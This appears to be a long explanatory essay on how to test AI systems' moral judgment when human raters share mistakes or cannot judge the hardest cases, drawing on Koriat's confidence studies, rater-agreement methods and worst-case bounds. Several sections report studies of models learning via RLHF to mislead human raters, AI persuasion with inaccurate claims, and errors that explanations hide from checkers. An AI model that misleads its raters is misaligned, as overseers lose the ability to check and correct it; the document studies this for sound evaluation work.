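Comparing safety scores with general ability across models gives unstable answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on recognising unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages success on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that models correctly called safe. Whether the safety test seemed to measure knowledge therefore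 depended on the metric. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, also disappeared with results from 18 models.

Testing knowledge on the same cases is more informative. The evaluator asks the model the factual questions that each hard case depends on, then splits the 80 cases by whether the model answered them correctly. Suppose it knew the facts in 40 cases and reached the reference verdict in 34 of them, or 85%, but in only 14 of the other 40. The model did as well on the hard cases where it knew the facts as on the middle stratum, so ignorance probably explains most of the further drop. If it had reached the verdict in 24 cases in each group, ignorance of those facts would explain none of the drop. Giving the model the missing facts and scoring it again would be a stronger test.

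Repeating each question also shows whether a model's errors are consistent. A score of 60% could mean that the model gives the right verdict in 60% of its attempts at every case, or that it is always right on 48 cases and always wrong on 32. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated these two kinds of error by collecting at least 30 answers per question in most of its experiments. On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of the error where models reasoned for longer, and those questions were generally harder. Inconsistent errors don't fit well with the idea that a model has firm values that differ from people's. Consistent errors fit that idea better, but a fixed misconception would also produce them.

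A flat trend is reassuring only if the test could have detected a decline. Putting cases in the wrong strata flattens the trend, and so does using cases with the relevant facts already picked out. Kilov and colleagues object that most moral tests use such cases, so the model doesn't have to notice what matters. A model that scores 85% in every stratum of such a test may still do badly when a user leaves out the important detail. A model could also produce a flat trend by learning to predict people's verdicts without sharing their values.

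A rising trend would be stranger. It could occur because the hard stratum contains famous dilemmas whose standard answers the model has memorised, or because the model refuses to answer simple questions that sound dangerous. If neither explains the trend, errors on easy cases are more worrying than errors on hard ones, because missing knowledge is a less likely cause. Someone who misjudges a placebo trial may not know enough about medicine. But if a model correctly identifies the owner of a lunch and interprets the question, yet consistently approves of someone else eating it, the model probably gives the owner's claim less weight than people do.

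## Cases on which raters agree and are wrong

An error on an easy case is informative about a model only if the reference verdict is right. If most raters share a mistake, they will agree with one another, answer quickly and feel sure, so an evaluator who sorts cases by either disagreement or response time will put the case in the easy stratum. If the evaluator also uses the majority verdict as the reference, models will gain a point for repeating the mistake and lose one for avoiding it.

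A case is *consensually wrong* when most raters agree on a verdict that the reference standard shows to be wrong. Such cases can't exist if the standard is what most people in the same population think. The problem arises when an evaluator wants considered judgments or expert verdicts but uses a quick poll because it is cheaper.

### Koriat's experiment

The psychologist Asher Koriat studied shared mistakes using factual questions, which have an answer key. In Koriat (2008), *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, 41 psychology students at the University of Haifa answered 105 general-knowledge questions with two options each. They pressed a key when they had finished reading a question, and a computer timed how long they then took to choose. Next they rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. After a short break, they answered every question again.

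Koriat counted a question as having a consensus if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer, which is more agreement than guessing would probably produce. The consensus was correct on 35 questions and wrong on 13, and the other 57 had no consensus. The table shows the average correlations within each student's answers, and how often students gave the same answer the second time.

| Consensus | Questions | Confidence and accuracy | Decision time and accuracy | Answers repeated |
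|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | +0.47 | −0.26 | 89.8% |
| Wrong | 13 | −0.24 | +0.20 | 83.7% |
| None | 57 | +0.04 | +0.01 | 79.5% |

Confident answers and fast answers were more likely to be right when the consensus was correct, but more likely to be wrong when it was not. Based on the published averages, students were about 70% confident in their wrong answers and 66% confident in their right ones on the 13 questions where the consensus was wrong. Of the 39 students in this comparison, 29 were more confident when they were wrong.

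Koriat divided the students into a better-informed group, who got 63.4% of all the questions right, and a less-informed group, who got 52.8% right. Both groups showed the same reversal. All the students were on one course, however, so the comparison doesn't show what specialists would have done.

If an evaluator had put every question with a consensus in the easy stratum and used the majority answer as the key, 13 of the 48 "easy" questions (27%) would have had the wrong key. A model that answered every question correctly would have scored 35 out of 48 (73%), while a model that shared the students' misconceptions would have scored 100%.

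The 27% figure does not show how common shared mistakes are, because it depends on how Koriat chose the questions. Koriat deliberately included deceptive questions, some of them from earlier research, and ran several pilot tests to make sure there were enough. The study needed them to distinguish whether confidence follows correctness or popularity, since the popular answer to most ordinary questions is also the correct one. A sample of the moral questions that people ask AI systems might contain far fewer consensually wrong cases, or more.

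Requiring stronger agreement might reduce the problem, but the experiment provides little evidence on this. More than 90% of students agreed on each of eight questions, and they were wrong about one. One in eight is a lower share than 13 in 48, but with only eight questions the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 47%.

When checkability is below 0.5, as it is in these cases, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. On the 13 consensually wrong questions, students gave the right answer 22.9% of the time on average. If checkability were 0.229 on each of them, the majority of five raters would be right only about 8% of the time.

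### The self-consistency model

Koriat, in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), proposes that someone choosing between two answers recalls a few considerations, picks the answer that most of them favour, and feels confident to the extent that the considerations agree. People with similar experience draw these considerations from much the same pool. On this account, a person's confidence reflects how likely they would be to choose the same answer again, though they take it as a sign that they are right.

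When asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, many people choose Sydney quickly and confidently because they recall that it is bigger, that they have seen pictures of its opera house, and that they know someone who has been there. Someone who half remembers a lesson about Canberra has to weigh that memory against the same considerations, and so takes longer and feels less sure of the correct answer.

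*Views That Are Shared With Others Are Expressed With Greater Confidence* (Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz, 2016) describes a simple simulation of the process. A simulated person recalls considerations at random, one at a time, stops once three in a row favour the same answer or after seven in total, and chooses the answer with more support. The table below gives the probabilities calculated exactly rather than by simulation.

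| Share of the pool that favours the popular answer | People who choose it | Considerations recalled by majority / minority | Share supporting own answer, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 5.1 / 5.4 | 78% / 72% |
| 70% | 86% | 4.7 / 5.5 | 82% / 71% |
| 80% | 96% | 4.2 / 5.4 | 87% / 71% |

People in the majority recall fewer considerations before they stop, and more of those considerations agree. They should therefore be faster and more confident than people in the minority, whether or not the majority is correct, and the gap should widen as the majority grows. In the basic drift-diffusion model, by contrast, both groups take equally long.

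The table also shows that the share of people who choose an answer can exceed the share of considerations that favour it. When 70% of the considerations favour one answer, 86% of people choose it. An evaluator who sees a consensus score of 0.86 might conclude that little supports the other answer, although 30% of the considerations people could have recalled favour it. If the decisive consideration is missing from the pool, adding raters from the same population will not supply it.

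The model applies equally to questions without an answer key. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz review experiments in which people said whether they agreed with beliefs such as "Powerful people tend to exploit others", whether they were for or against things such as capital punishment, and whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat. People again gave the majority response faster and with more confidence. Across these three kinds of question, majority responses took 4.44 seconds on average and minority responses took 4.90 seconds.

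Social pressure may add to this pattern, since people may hesitate to express an unpopular view, but the pattern can arise without it. Participants answered alone, and the difference in confidence was about as large when they compared the lengths of lines or the areas of shapes, where they had little reason to conform. The difference in response time was larger on these neutral tasks, at 4.19 seconds against 4.93. When people answered the same question repeatedly, they were also more confident in their more usual answer than in departures from it.

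### From facts to moral judgments

The finding that people give popular answers faster and more confidently held for social attitudes and beliefs, so it probably extends to moral judgments, though perhaps not in every case. Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, re-examined data on how sure people were that they would, or would not, recognise an answer they could not recall. Across 90 questions, the average correlation between the strength of someone's feeling and the share of other people who felt the same way was 0.22, but the correlation for single questions ranged from −0.41 to 0.90. The differences between questions were partly stable when the researchers split the participants into two groups, so people seem to share considerations on some questions and rely on personal ones on others.

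When raters bring different personal considerations to a moral case, their mistakes are more likely to differ, so the case will look contested. Shared mistakes are a greater risk when all the raters have learned the same thing or lack the same knowledge.

Whether the popular verdict on a moral case can be wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. The clearest examples rest on a factual mistake. Suppose 90% of lay raters condemn a placebo trial because they wrongly assume an effective treatment exists. Like people who choose Sydney as Australia's capital, they are wrong by their own standards, because they would change their verdict if they knew the facts.

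In other cases, raters may know the facts but give some people's interests too little weight. Many societies accepted slavery, and a poll of their free citizens might have shown a high consensus score and short response times. To call that verdict wrong, an evaluator has to claim that its supporters would have abandoned it after proper reflection, or that it was wrong whatever they thought. Most people today would accept at least the second claim. But an evaluator who makes either claim about a present-day consensus will find it much harder to persuade the people who share it. Experiments on attitudes can show that people are confident about a popular view, but not that the view is mistaken.

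People may also be less reliable about moral questions than about general knowledge. Koriat argues that confidence usually goes with accuracy because experience gives people mostly accurate considerations to draw on. Someone who is wrong about the capital of Australia may find out from a map or a quiz, but raters get little feedback when harm is delayed or spread thinly across many people, so shared mistakes may be most common in those cases. Koriat's questions don't test this, however.

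### How AI answers affect raters' errors

The students in Koriat's experiment could draw only on their own considerations. People who rate an AI's answer also read the considerations it gives, and a persuasive answer can lead many of them to the same mistake.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to measure this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers trained small language models to answer reading questions and write computer programs. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and compared the results from before and after training.

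| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people accepted the models' wrong answers much more often, although the models had not become noticeably more accurate. Raters put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds, up from 540). On the reading task, they also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. An evaluator could not have told from the raters' time or confidence that the answers had become harder to check.

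It is doubtful whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the study's software. During training, the software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, so roughly 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers had no access to the story. A model that can't find the right answer, and gets no extra reward for giving it, can learn little except how to sound convincing.

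Chandna and his co-authors repeated the first of the three settings with a newer model, the full stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model with the cut stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on both the older model and the missing text. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the other two settings, and they still consider the general risk plausible. The 2024 study is good evidence that people can fail to notice when wrong answers become more persuasive, but weak evidence that standard training makes wrong answers more persuasive.

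More recent work asks whether a model's explanation helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this *error verifiability*. Their measure divides a model's answers into four groups according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the explanation. It then averages the share of correct judgments, with the explanation, across the groups:

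v = ¼ (v_right,easy + v_right,hard + v_wrong,easy + v_wrong,hard)

"Easy" here means the rater judged the answer correctly without help. The averaging matters because most answers from a good model are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything judges 90% of its answers correctly but scores only 0.5 on this measure, because they catch no errors.

In a test with 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. Each figure is based on about 150 judgments, so the drop could easily be due to chance, but the explanations clearly didn't produce the large improvement one might expect.

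Zhu, Truong and colleagues used AI models as raters in their larger comparisons. One open model, Tulu 3.1, became more accurate during training, but training on preferences made some of its errors harder to catch. Among wrong answers to school mathematics problems that had fooled the raters at first, the share they caught after seeing the explanation fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Selection may explain part of this, because a strong model makes fewer mistakes and those that remain may be on problems where any mistake is hard to see. Sorting answers by whether a rater could judge them unaided only roughly corrects for this.

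Adding new information to the explanations helped. Having another model check each factual claim and mark the doubtful ones raised verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086 on two sets of factual questions. Comparing an answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out the inconsistencies helped in mathematics, but not reliably on factual questions. Rewriting the explanations in simpler or more orderly language didn't reliably help, and neither did making them sound less certain.

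The study focused on mathematics and factual knowledge, but a similar division seems likely for moral questions. A checker can mark a false claim that an effective treatment exists, but it can't mark a sentence as false for ignoring the interests of the patients on placebo. A rater who hasn't thought of those interests may find the explanation complete.

AI systems can also persuade people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people discussed policies in Britain by text with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing, shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more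 than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

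Most of the policies had no correct answer, so being persuaded was not necessarily an error. The researchers also instructed the AI systems to persuade, which an adviser would not normally do. The effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later among people who responded to a follow-up. But raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, before the effect would have faded.

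Persuasion can also move a case into the wrong stratum. When an AI system argued for a position, 48% of the people who had at first opposed it ended up supporting it. Suppose that raters are evenly divided on a moral question, 48% of those against change sides after reading the AI's argument, and nobody moves the other way. The consensus score rises from 0.50 to 0.74, so a contested case starts to look fairly settled. The raters' agreement would come from reading the same argument, so it would not be independent evidence that the argument was right.

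An evaluator who wants to learn how people judge a question should measure disagreement before raters see the AI's answer. To learn how well raters check the answer, the evaluator has to measure disagreement again after they have seen it. Greater agreement the second time does not by itself mean that the answer has made the case easier to check.

### The four proxies on consensually wrong cases

Raters agree on these cases by definition, so disagreement cannot identify them. In Koriat's experiment, the average consensus score was about 0.77 on questions the majority got wrong and about 0.8 on questions it got right. Response stability was slightly more informative. Students repeated 83.7% of their answers when the majority was wrong and 89.8% when it was right. But the questions the majority got right included more on which nearly everyone agreed, which may explain much of the difference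 in stability.

Decision time is little better for spotting a wrong consensus, since Koriat found no significant overall difference in it between questions with a right consensus and those with a wrong one. When the consensus was wrong, slower answers were more often right, but an evaluator can't use this without already knowing which questions those are. Longer time limits don't help raters who lack the fact they need, can't look it up and feel too sure to try.

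Stakes ratings do not depend on whether the majority is right. Raters can recognise that a placebo trial involves life and death and still share a mistaken belief about the alternatives. A high rating gives the case more weight in the score, but if the answer key contains the raters' mistake, the model that avoids the mistake loses the extra points. If raters overlook a harm, as they did with radon, the stakes rating will also be low, and the case will look both easy and unimportant.

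A comparison between experts and lay people is the only one of the four that can expose a shared mistake directly. In the placebo example, suppose 10% of lay raters approve of the trial, compared with 90% of specialists, who know that no effective treatment exists. The gap G is then 0.8, which gives the evaluator a reason to find out why the groups disagree. The comparison works because the specialists know the particular thing the public has missed. General ability doesn't guarantee that knowledge, and Koriat's better-informed students were still misled by the same questions.

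If experts share the public's mistake, the gap will be close to zero. Physicists once agreed that the luminiferous aether existed, so a panel of them would have confirmed the public's view. Panel members may also have learned from the same textbooks or worked in the same institutions, and then adding members will help as little as adding lay raters does. For moral cases that depend on a medical or legal fact, a suitable specialist probably exists. When the public knows the facts but gives someone's interests too little weight, it is much less clear who the specialist would be. The best candidates may be the people whose interests are at stake, but they are not experts in the usual sense and could be as biased in their own favour as others are against them.

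Even a good panel only catches errors in the cases it sees. Experts are expensive, so an evaluator might reasonably ask lay raters first and send the panel only the cases they disagree on. In Koriat's experiment, this procedure would have sent the experts the 57 questions without a consensus, but none of the 13 on which the majority was wrong.

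## Why the hardest stratum lacks answers, and how cases can be supplied

A panel of experts can't supply the reference verdict for a case that the experts can't judge either. Geoengineering may be one, since the players in ARIA's simulations could not even agree on how to govern it. Cases like this belong in the hardest stratum, and there is a simple argument that no evaluator can score a model on them:

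1. To score a model on a case, an evaluator needs a reference verdict.
2. The reference verdict has to come from someone who can judge the case.
3. Nobody can judge the hardest cases.
4. The hardest stratum is therefore empty, or full of cases that nobody can score.

If the argument is right, sorting cases by difficulty can reveal failures on moderately hard cases but gives no evidence about the cases where human oversight is weakest.

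The argument does not apply if the reference verdict is the majority view, because a large enough poll will identify the majority even when opinion splits 51/49. It does apply to considered judgments and expert verdicts, but step 3 is too strong. A placebo trial might have a checkability of 0.1 for a lay rater and 0.9 for a specialist, so an evaluator can put it in the hardest stratum for lay people and still use specialists' verdicts to score a model on it. GPQA Diamond consists entirely of questions like this. The argument rules out scoring only on cases that no rater the evaluator can recruit could check at any available budget.

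Step 2 has exceptions too. Someone who deliberately spoils a good answer knows what is wrong with it, even if they would have missed the same error in someone else's work. A later generation may also settle a question that earlier ones could not. Step 1 is false for tests that only check for contradictions between a model's own verdicts. Evaluators can use each exception to supply some of the missing cases.

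### How dataset builders treat split cases

The hardest stratum is often empty because researchers removed the difficult cases before finding out whether anyone could judge them. An early example is ETHICS, a large set of moral scenarios that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. They wanted clear-cut scenarios, so they removed those on which raters disagreed. This was sensible when language models still failed many easy cases, but a high score on ETHICS doesn't show how well a model judges contested ones.

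Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that people could settle many ETHICS scenarios from the wording or the plausibility of the facts, without much moral judgment. They selected 500 that seemed to require moral judgment, had three people label each one, and excluded any without a majority label. But three raters choosing between two labels always produce a majority unless an answer is missing, and the published scores imply that 497 of the 500 scenarios remained. Scenarios with a two-to-one split counted as much as unanimous ones, so the leading models' scores of 88 to 89% don't show how they did on the split cases.

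Stricter rules remove much more. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of correct and flawed answers in medicine and other specialist subjects. For the medical dataset, two clinicians answered each of 319 difficult exam questions, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 of the questions, neither clinician gave the answer in the key. The researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they left these questions out of their results. Excluding them is reasonable for a dataset that needs reliable answers, but it removed 30% of the questions, probably including many of the hardest.

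In another dataset, specialists in law, surgery and the invented language Lojban checked AI-written arguments sentence by sentence. The researchers excluded 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%) because the specialists disagreed about whether they contained an error.

Researchers can ask an expert to decide split cases instead of dropping them. This works well when the answer can be checked. Recchia and colleagues gave a university lecturer in computer science 32 programming problems on which the annotators disagreed with each other or with the original label. A lecturer can settle such a dispute by running the program.

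Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) used experts differently in *D2VBench*, a set of 10,000 Chinese-language dilemmas. In one, a pesticide dealer has to decide whether to switch to safer products, although farmers, competitors and the dealer's own father object. Two annotators checked each dilemma, and when they disagreed, experts on values decided whether the dilemma and its possible answers were good enough to include. The experts did not decide which answer was right.

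Annotators marked one of four actions in each dilemma as the closest to "universal values", and this action gets 1.5 times the weight of the others. But a model's score is a weighted average over the actions that its answer matches, so the weight cancels out if the answer matches only one action. A model that recommends a worse action can therefore score as well as one that recommends the preferred action, provided it covers the same share of the considerations listed for the action it recommends. This means the score mainly measures thoroughness. Raising the weight from 1.1 to 1.9 changed every model's score by less than one point out of 100.

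*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) keeps cases on which people disagree and doesn't assign them correct answers. Each of its 1,200 scenarios sets a company rule against a business goal. For example, a customer breaks a new product and asks for an exchange that the warranty doesn't cover. Seven people judged each scenario, choosing to follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11), and the researchers concluded that a majority verdict would be the wrong standard. They instead compared the distribution of each model's choices with the distribution of human choices.

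This keeps every case in the test, but it measures how closely a model resembles people rather than how well it judges. When breaking the rule would help the employee win a bonus or a promotion, people broke it 20.1% of the time, up from 10.9% without such pressure. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss broke it at most 4% of the time. The models lose points for this, although many of the people who broke the rule might agree on reflection that the models were right. The comparison also pools scenarios of the same type, so a model could match the human split exactly while breaking the rules in the wrong scenarios.

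### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can also leave cases unlabelled and work out how much they could change the result. Suppose that 15% of the cases in a test have no reference verdict, and a model is right on 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is lowest if it is wrong on every unlabelled case and highest if it is right on every one:

lowest = 0.85 × 0.92 = 78.2%

highest = 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 = 93.2%

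The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys with missing answers. The range is as wide as the unlabelled share, so testing more cases of the same kind does not narrow it. An evaluator who reports only the 92% in effect assumes that the model does equally well on the cases nobody could label.

Further assumptions narrow the range, and the table shows what each one contributes.

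| Assumption about the unlabelled cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2–93.2% |
| The model does at least as well as a coin toss | 85.7–93.2% |
| The model does no better than on the labelled cases | 78.2–92.0% |
| Both | 85.7–92.0% |

The coin-toss assumption may be false. If people share a mistake and the model has learned it from them, the model will do worse than chance on those cases.

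The bounds on accuracy are widest for the hardest stratum, where the evaluator most needs a result. Suppose this stratum makes up 20% of the test, includes all the unlabelled cases, and has reference verdicts for only a quarter of its cases. If the model is right on 60% of that quarter, its accuracy on the whole stratum could be anything from 15% to 90%.

The difference between two models' accuracies can be estimated more precisely than either accuracy alone. If there are only two possible verdicts, an unlabelled case on which both models agree can't favour either of them. Suppose a second model is right on 88% of the labelled cases, and the two models differ on a fifth of the unlabelled cases, or 3% of the test. The labelled cases give the first model a lead of 3.4 points in overall accuracy, and the unlabelled ones can change this by at most 3 points either way, so its lead is between 0.4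 and 6.4 points. The first model is therefore ahead on this test, even though the second model's possible range of overall accuracy, 74.8% to 89.8%, overlaps heavily with the first's. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty about the lead, but the comparison doesn't require knowing the right verdict on any unlabelled case.

### Extending the trend

Extending the trend from the easier strata can give a wrong estimate of a model's accuracy on the unlabelled cases. The model in the earlier example scored 95% on easy cases and 85% on middle ones. A straight line through those scores predicts 75% on the hard stratum, but the model scored 60%. The evaluator could detect this error only because the hard stratum had reference verdicts.

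Adding more strata would not solve the problem. One model might learn to give the right verdict, while another learns to give whatever verdict raters will approve. The two would have the same scores and trends on every case that people judge correctly, and would differ only on cases that people get wrong. An evaluator who extends the trend assumes that the model has learned to give the right verdict, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out.

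### Raters with more knowledge or time

The most direct way to supply the missing answers is to choose cases that are hard for one group of people and have a more capable group judge them. Anthropic proposed a similar design in 2022, using tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided people and the AI systems of the time fail. For value judgments, an evaluator could give lay raters ten minutes to judge an AI's advice about a placebo trial, and give research ethicists a day to settle the reference verdict. The approach also works when the groups differ only in how much time they have, such as a minute or an hour to read a contract.

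The evaluator then has scored cases that are in the hardest stratum for the weaker raters, and can measure how often the AI misleads them. To draw conclusions about cases no one can resolve, the evaluator must assume that people fail on those cases for similar reasons, which may not be true. A rater given one minute misses the unfair clause because they have not read it. A panel on geoengineering could read everything available and still not know what the particles would do to the weather, or how much weight to give the interests of people not yet born. Recchia and colleagues similarly warn that success on tasks made hard by withholding information may not carry over to more complex problems.

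It would help to use several pairs of groups, with the weaker group at a different disadvantage in each pair. The groups in one pair might differ in how much time they have, in another in medical knowledge, and in a third in experience of the situation, such as whether they have cared for a dying parent. If the AI misleads the weaker group about equally often in every pair, the cause of the weakness may not matter much. If it misleads them mostly when they lack knowledge, results from groups short of time will be a poor guide to cases where everyone lacks knowledge.

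### Planted errors

An evaluator can also start with a good answer and damage it. For one of their datasets, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft a flawed explanation for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, rewrote or modified 165 of the drafts. They aimed to make each error subtle enough to fool a non-specialist with internet access, and to make clear which step contained the first error. They then discarded seven questions because they disagreed with the original authors.

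Because the researchers know where the errors are, they can check whether a rater found the right error as well as whether the rater rejected the answer. In the medical dataset, where the errors were the AI's own, a single clinician correctly judged whether an answer was right or flawed 57.7% of the time, but identified the error the main reviewer had found in only 34.4% of the flawed answers. Programmers did even worse on arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. They described the same fault as another expert only 26% of the time, though some of these arguments had several faults.

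None of the five datasets covers value judgments, but an evaluator could plant errors in those too. The evaluator might take an analysis of the placebo trial that specialists accept and insert a false claim that no effective treatment exists, misquote the consent form, or delete the paragraph about the risks to patients on placebo. If lay raters caught 80% of the false claims but only 20% of the deletions, the evaluator would know that raters were likely to overlook an AI's omissions.

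Planting an error makes an answer harder to check, but somebody still has to be able to judge the question, because the method assumes that the original analysis was sound and that the change made it worse. This makes errors of weighting hard to supply. Suppose the evaluator edits an analysis so that it counts an older patient's life for less. In many medical cases, people disagree about whether this is an error, so the evaluator can't mark it as one without a reference verdict.

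Planted errors may also differ from those AI systems make. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are somewhat artificial and may not resemble the errors of a deceptive model. An evaluator can test this by mixing planted errors with real ones that experts have found and comparing how often raters catch each kind.

### Critiques that survive a challenge

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) evaluated answers to mathematics questions without an answer key. One AI model writes a question and its own answer, which other models can challenge. If the question survives, another model answers it, and the first model either accepts that answer or points to a specific error. A panel of other models rules on the claimed error. If the panel is not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate decides. An answer counts as correct if nobody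 proves a specific error in it.

Eight models wrote 352 questions and gave 2,464 answers, and the human judging took about 90 hours. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions. That is encouraging, but the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and almost any sensible test would rank such different models in roughly the right order.

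The judges had a much easier job than the models, because deciding whether one step is wrong takes less skill than solving the problem. GPT-3.5 was the worst of the eight models at answering questions, but as a judge it agreed with the human judges on 93% of claims. The percentages suggest a sample of only 61 claims, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

The method assumes that a wrong answer contains an error a judge can confirm from a small part of the answer. Some value judgments meet this condition. If an AI approves a contract with an unfair clause, a critic can quote the clause. But if the AI gives someone's interests too little weight, the critic can only point to the sentence where it does so. The judge then has to decide how much weight would be right, which is as hard as the original question. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their method works for ethical reasoning.

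Surviving a challenge also doesn't prove an answer is right, since the critics may miss the same errors as the answerer. Marro and colleagues drop any dispute that the human judges can't resolve, which for value judgments could again remove most of the hardest stratum. An evaluator who adopts the method should count the dropped cases as unlabelled and include them in the worst-case bounds.

### Longer deliberation

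When the standard is considered judgment, an evaluator can try to produce the verdicts by giving people what they need to consider a case properly. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one such procedure, deliberative polling, for questions of public policy. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small moderated groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again.

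The second set of answers is a better candidate for a reference verdict than a quick poll, provided that people changed their minds because of reasons and not pressure from a confident speaker. Using several separate groups helps to check this. Suppose ten groups each start evenly divided over a case. If nine of them finish with a majority for the same verdict, chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten coin tosses give nine or more matching results only about 2% of the time. If the groups split five to five, the outcome probably depended on who was in the room, and the case should stay unlabelled.

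The groups could still agree because they all read the same slanted briefing. To guard against this, the evaluator can have people on each side of the question write part of the material, or give some groups a different version. The labor required is a bigger obstacle. One case takes 120 person-days if ten groups of twelve people work on it for a day, so an evaluator could get verdicts on a few dozen cases at most. It would be best to draw those cases at random from the unlabelled stratum, because they would then give an estimate for the whole stratum if the groups reached a verdict on most of them.

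### Predicting other people's answers

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed an easier way to find the right answer when most people are wrong. They ask each person to answer the question and predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

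Suppose 60% of people think Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 85% of others to agree. The other 40% know it is Canberra, but expect 70% to say Sydney because it is a common mistake. The average prediction for Sydney is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70 = 79%. Only 60% chose it, so Canberra is more popular than predicted. This makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct. The method works because people who know the right answer can often predict the common mistake, while people who make the mistake do not realise there is a good case for another answer. Across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

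This could expose some cases where the consensus is wrong, without an expert. Suppose 90% of lay raters condemn the placebo trial and expect 95% to do so, while the 10% who know that no effective treatment exists expect 85% to condemn it. The average prediction is that 6% will approve, but 10% do, so the method favours approval. However, it would take more than 200 raters to be reasonably confident that this four-point difference was not due to chance.

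The method also assumes that one answer is correct and that some people have better evidence for it. Otherwise it may select whichever view is more common than people expect. Suppose 20% of people think it is acceptable to read a partner's private messages and correctly expect 20% to say so, while everyone else expects only 5%. The average prediction is 8%, so "acceptable" is surprisingly popular. But the minority may know nothing that the majority doesn't, and may simply keep quiet about an unpopular habit. An evaluator could use the method to choose which unanimous-looking cases to send to experts, but not to supply the verdicts.

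### Moral consensus that later reversed

Some cases can come from history, where large majorities held views that most people today consider wrong. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. An evaluator in 1958 would have put the question in the easiest stratum, with disapproval as the reference verdict.

Asking a current model about such marriages would be pointless, because the modern view appears throughout its training text. A useful test would need a model trained only on text written before opinion changed. The evaluator could then see whether the model repeats the consensus of that time or gives weight to the considerations that later changed people's minds. A good result would still be hard to interpret, because critics of the consensus were already publishing their arguments and the model might be repeating them.

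To use these cases, an evaluator has to assume that the later view is better. Few people would dispute this for interracial marriage, but a change in opinion is not always an improvement, and evaluators will naturally choose the changes they approve of. The evaluator also has to assume that today's mistakes resemble past ones. If people are now wrong about something with no historical parallel, such as how to treat AI systems, a model could do well on every past reversal and still share the mistake.

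### Tests that need no answer key

An evaluator can test a model on an unlabelled case by changing a detail that should not matter. If the model's verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whatever the right one is. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers in much the same way by varying the order of cases.

The results also tighten the worst-case bounds. If a model reverses its verdict on 40% of the unlabelled cases, at least 20% of its answers across both versions of those cases must be wrong. In the example with 15% of cases unlabelled, the upper bound then falls from 93.2% to 78.2 + 0.15 × 80 = 90.2%. The lower bound stays the same because a model can be consistent without being accurate, as it would be if it called everything acceptable.

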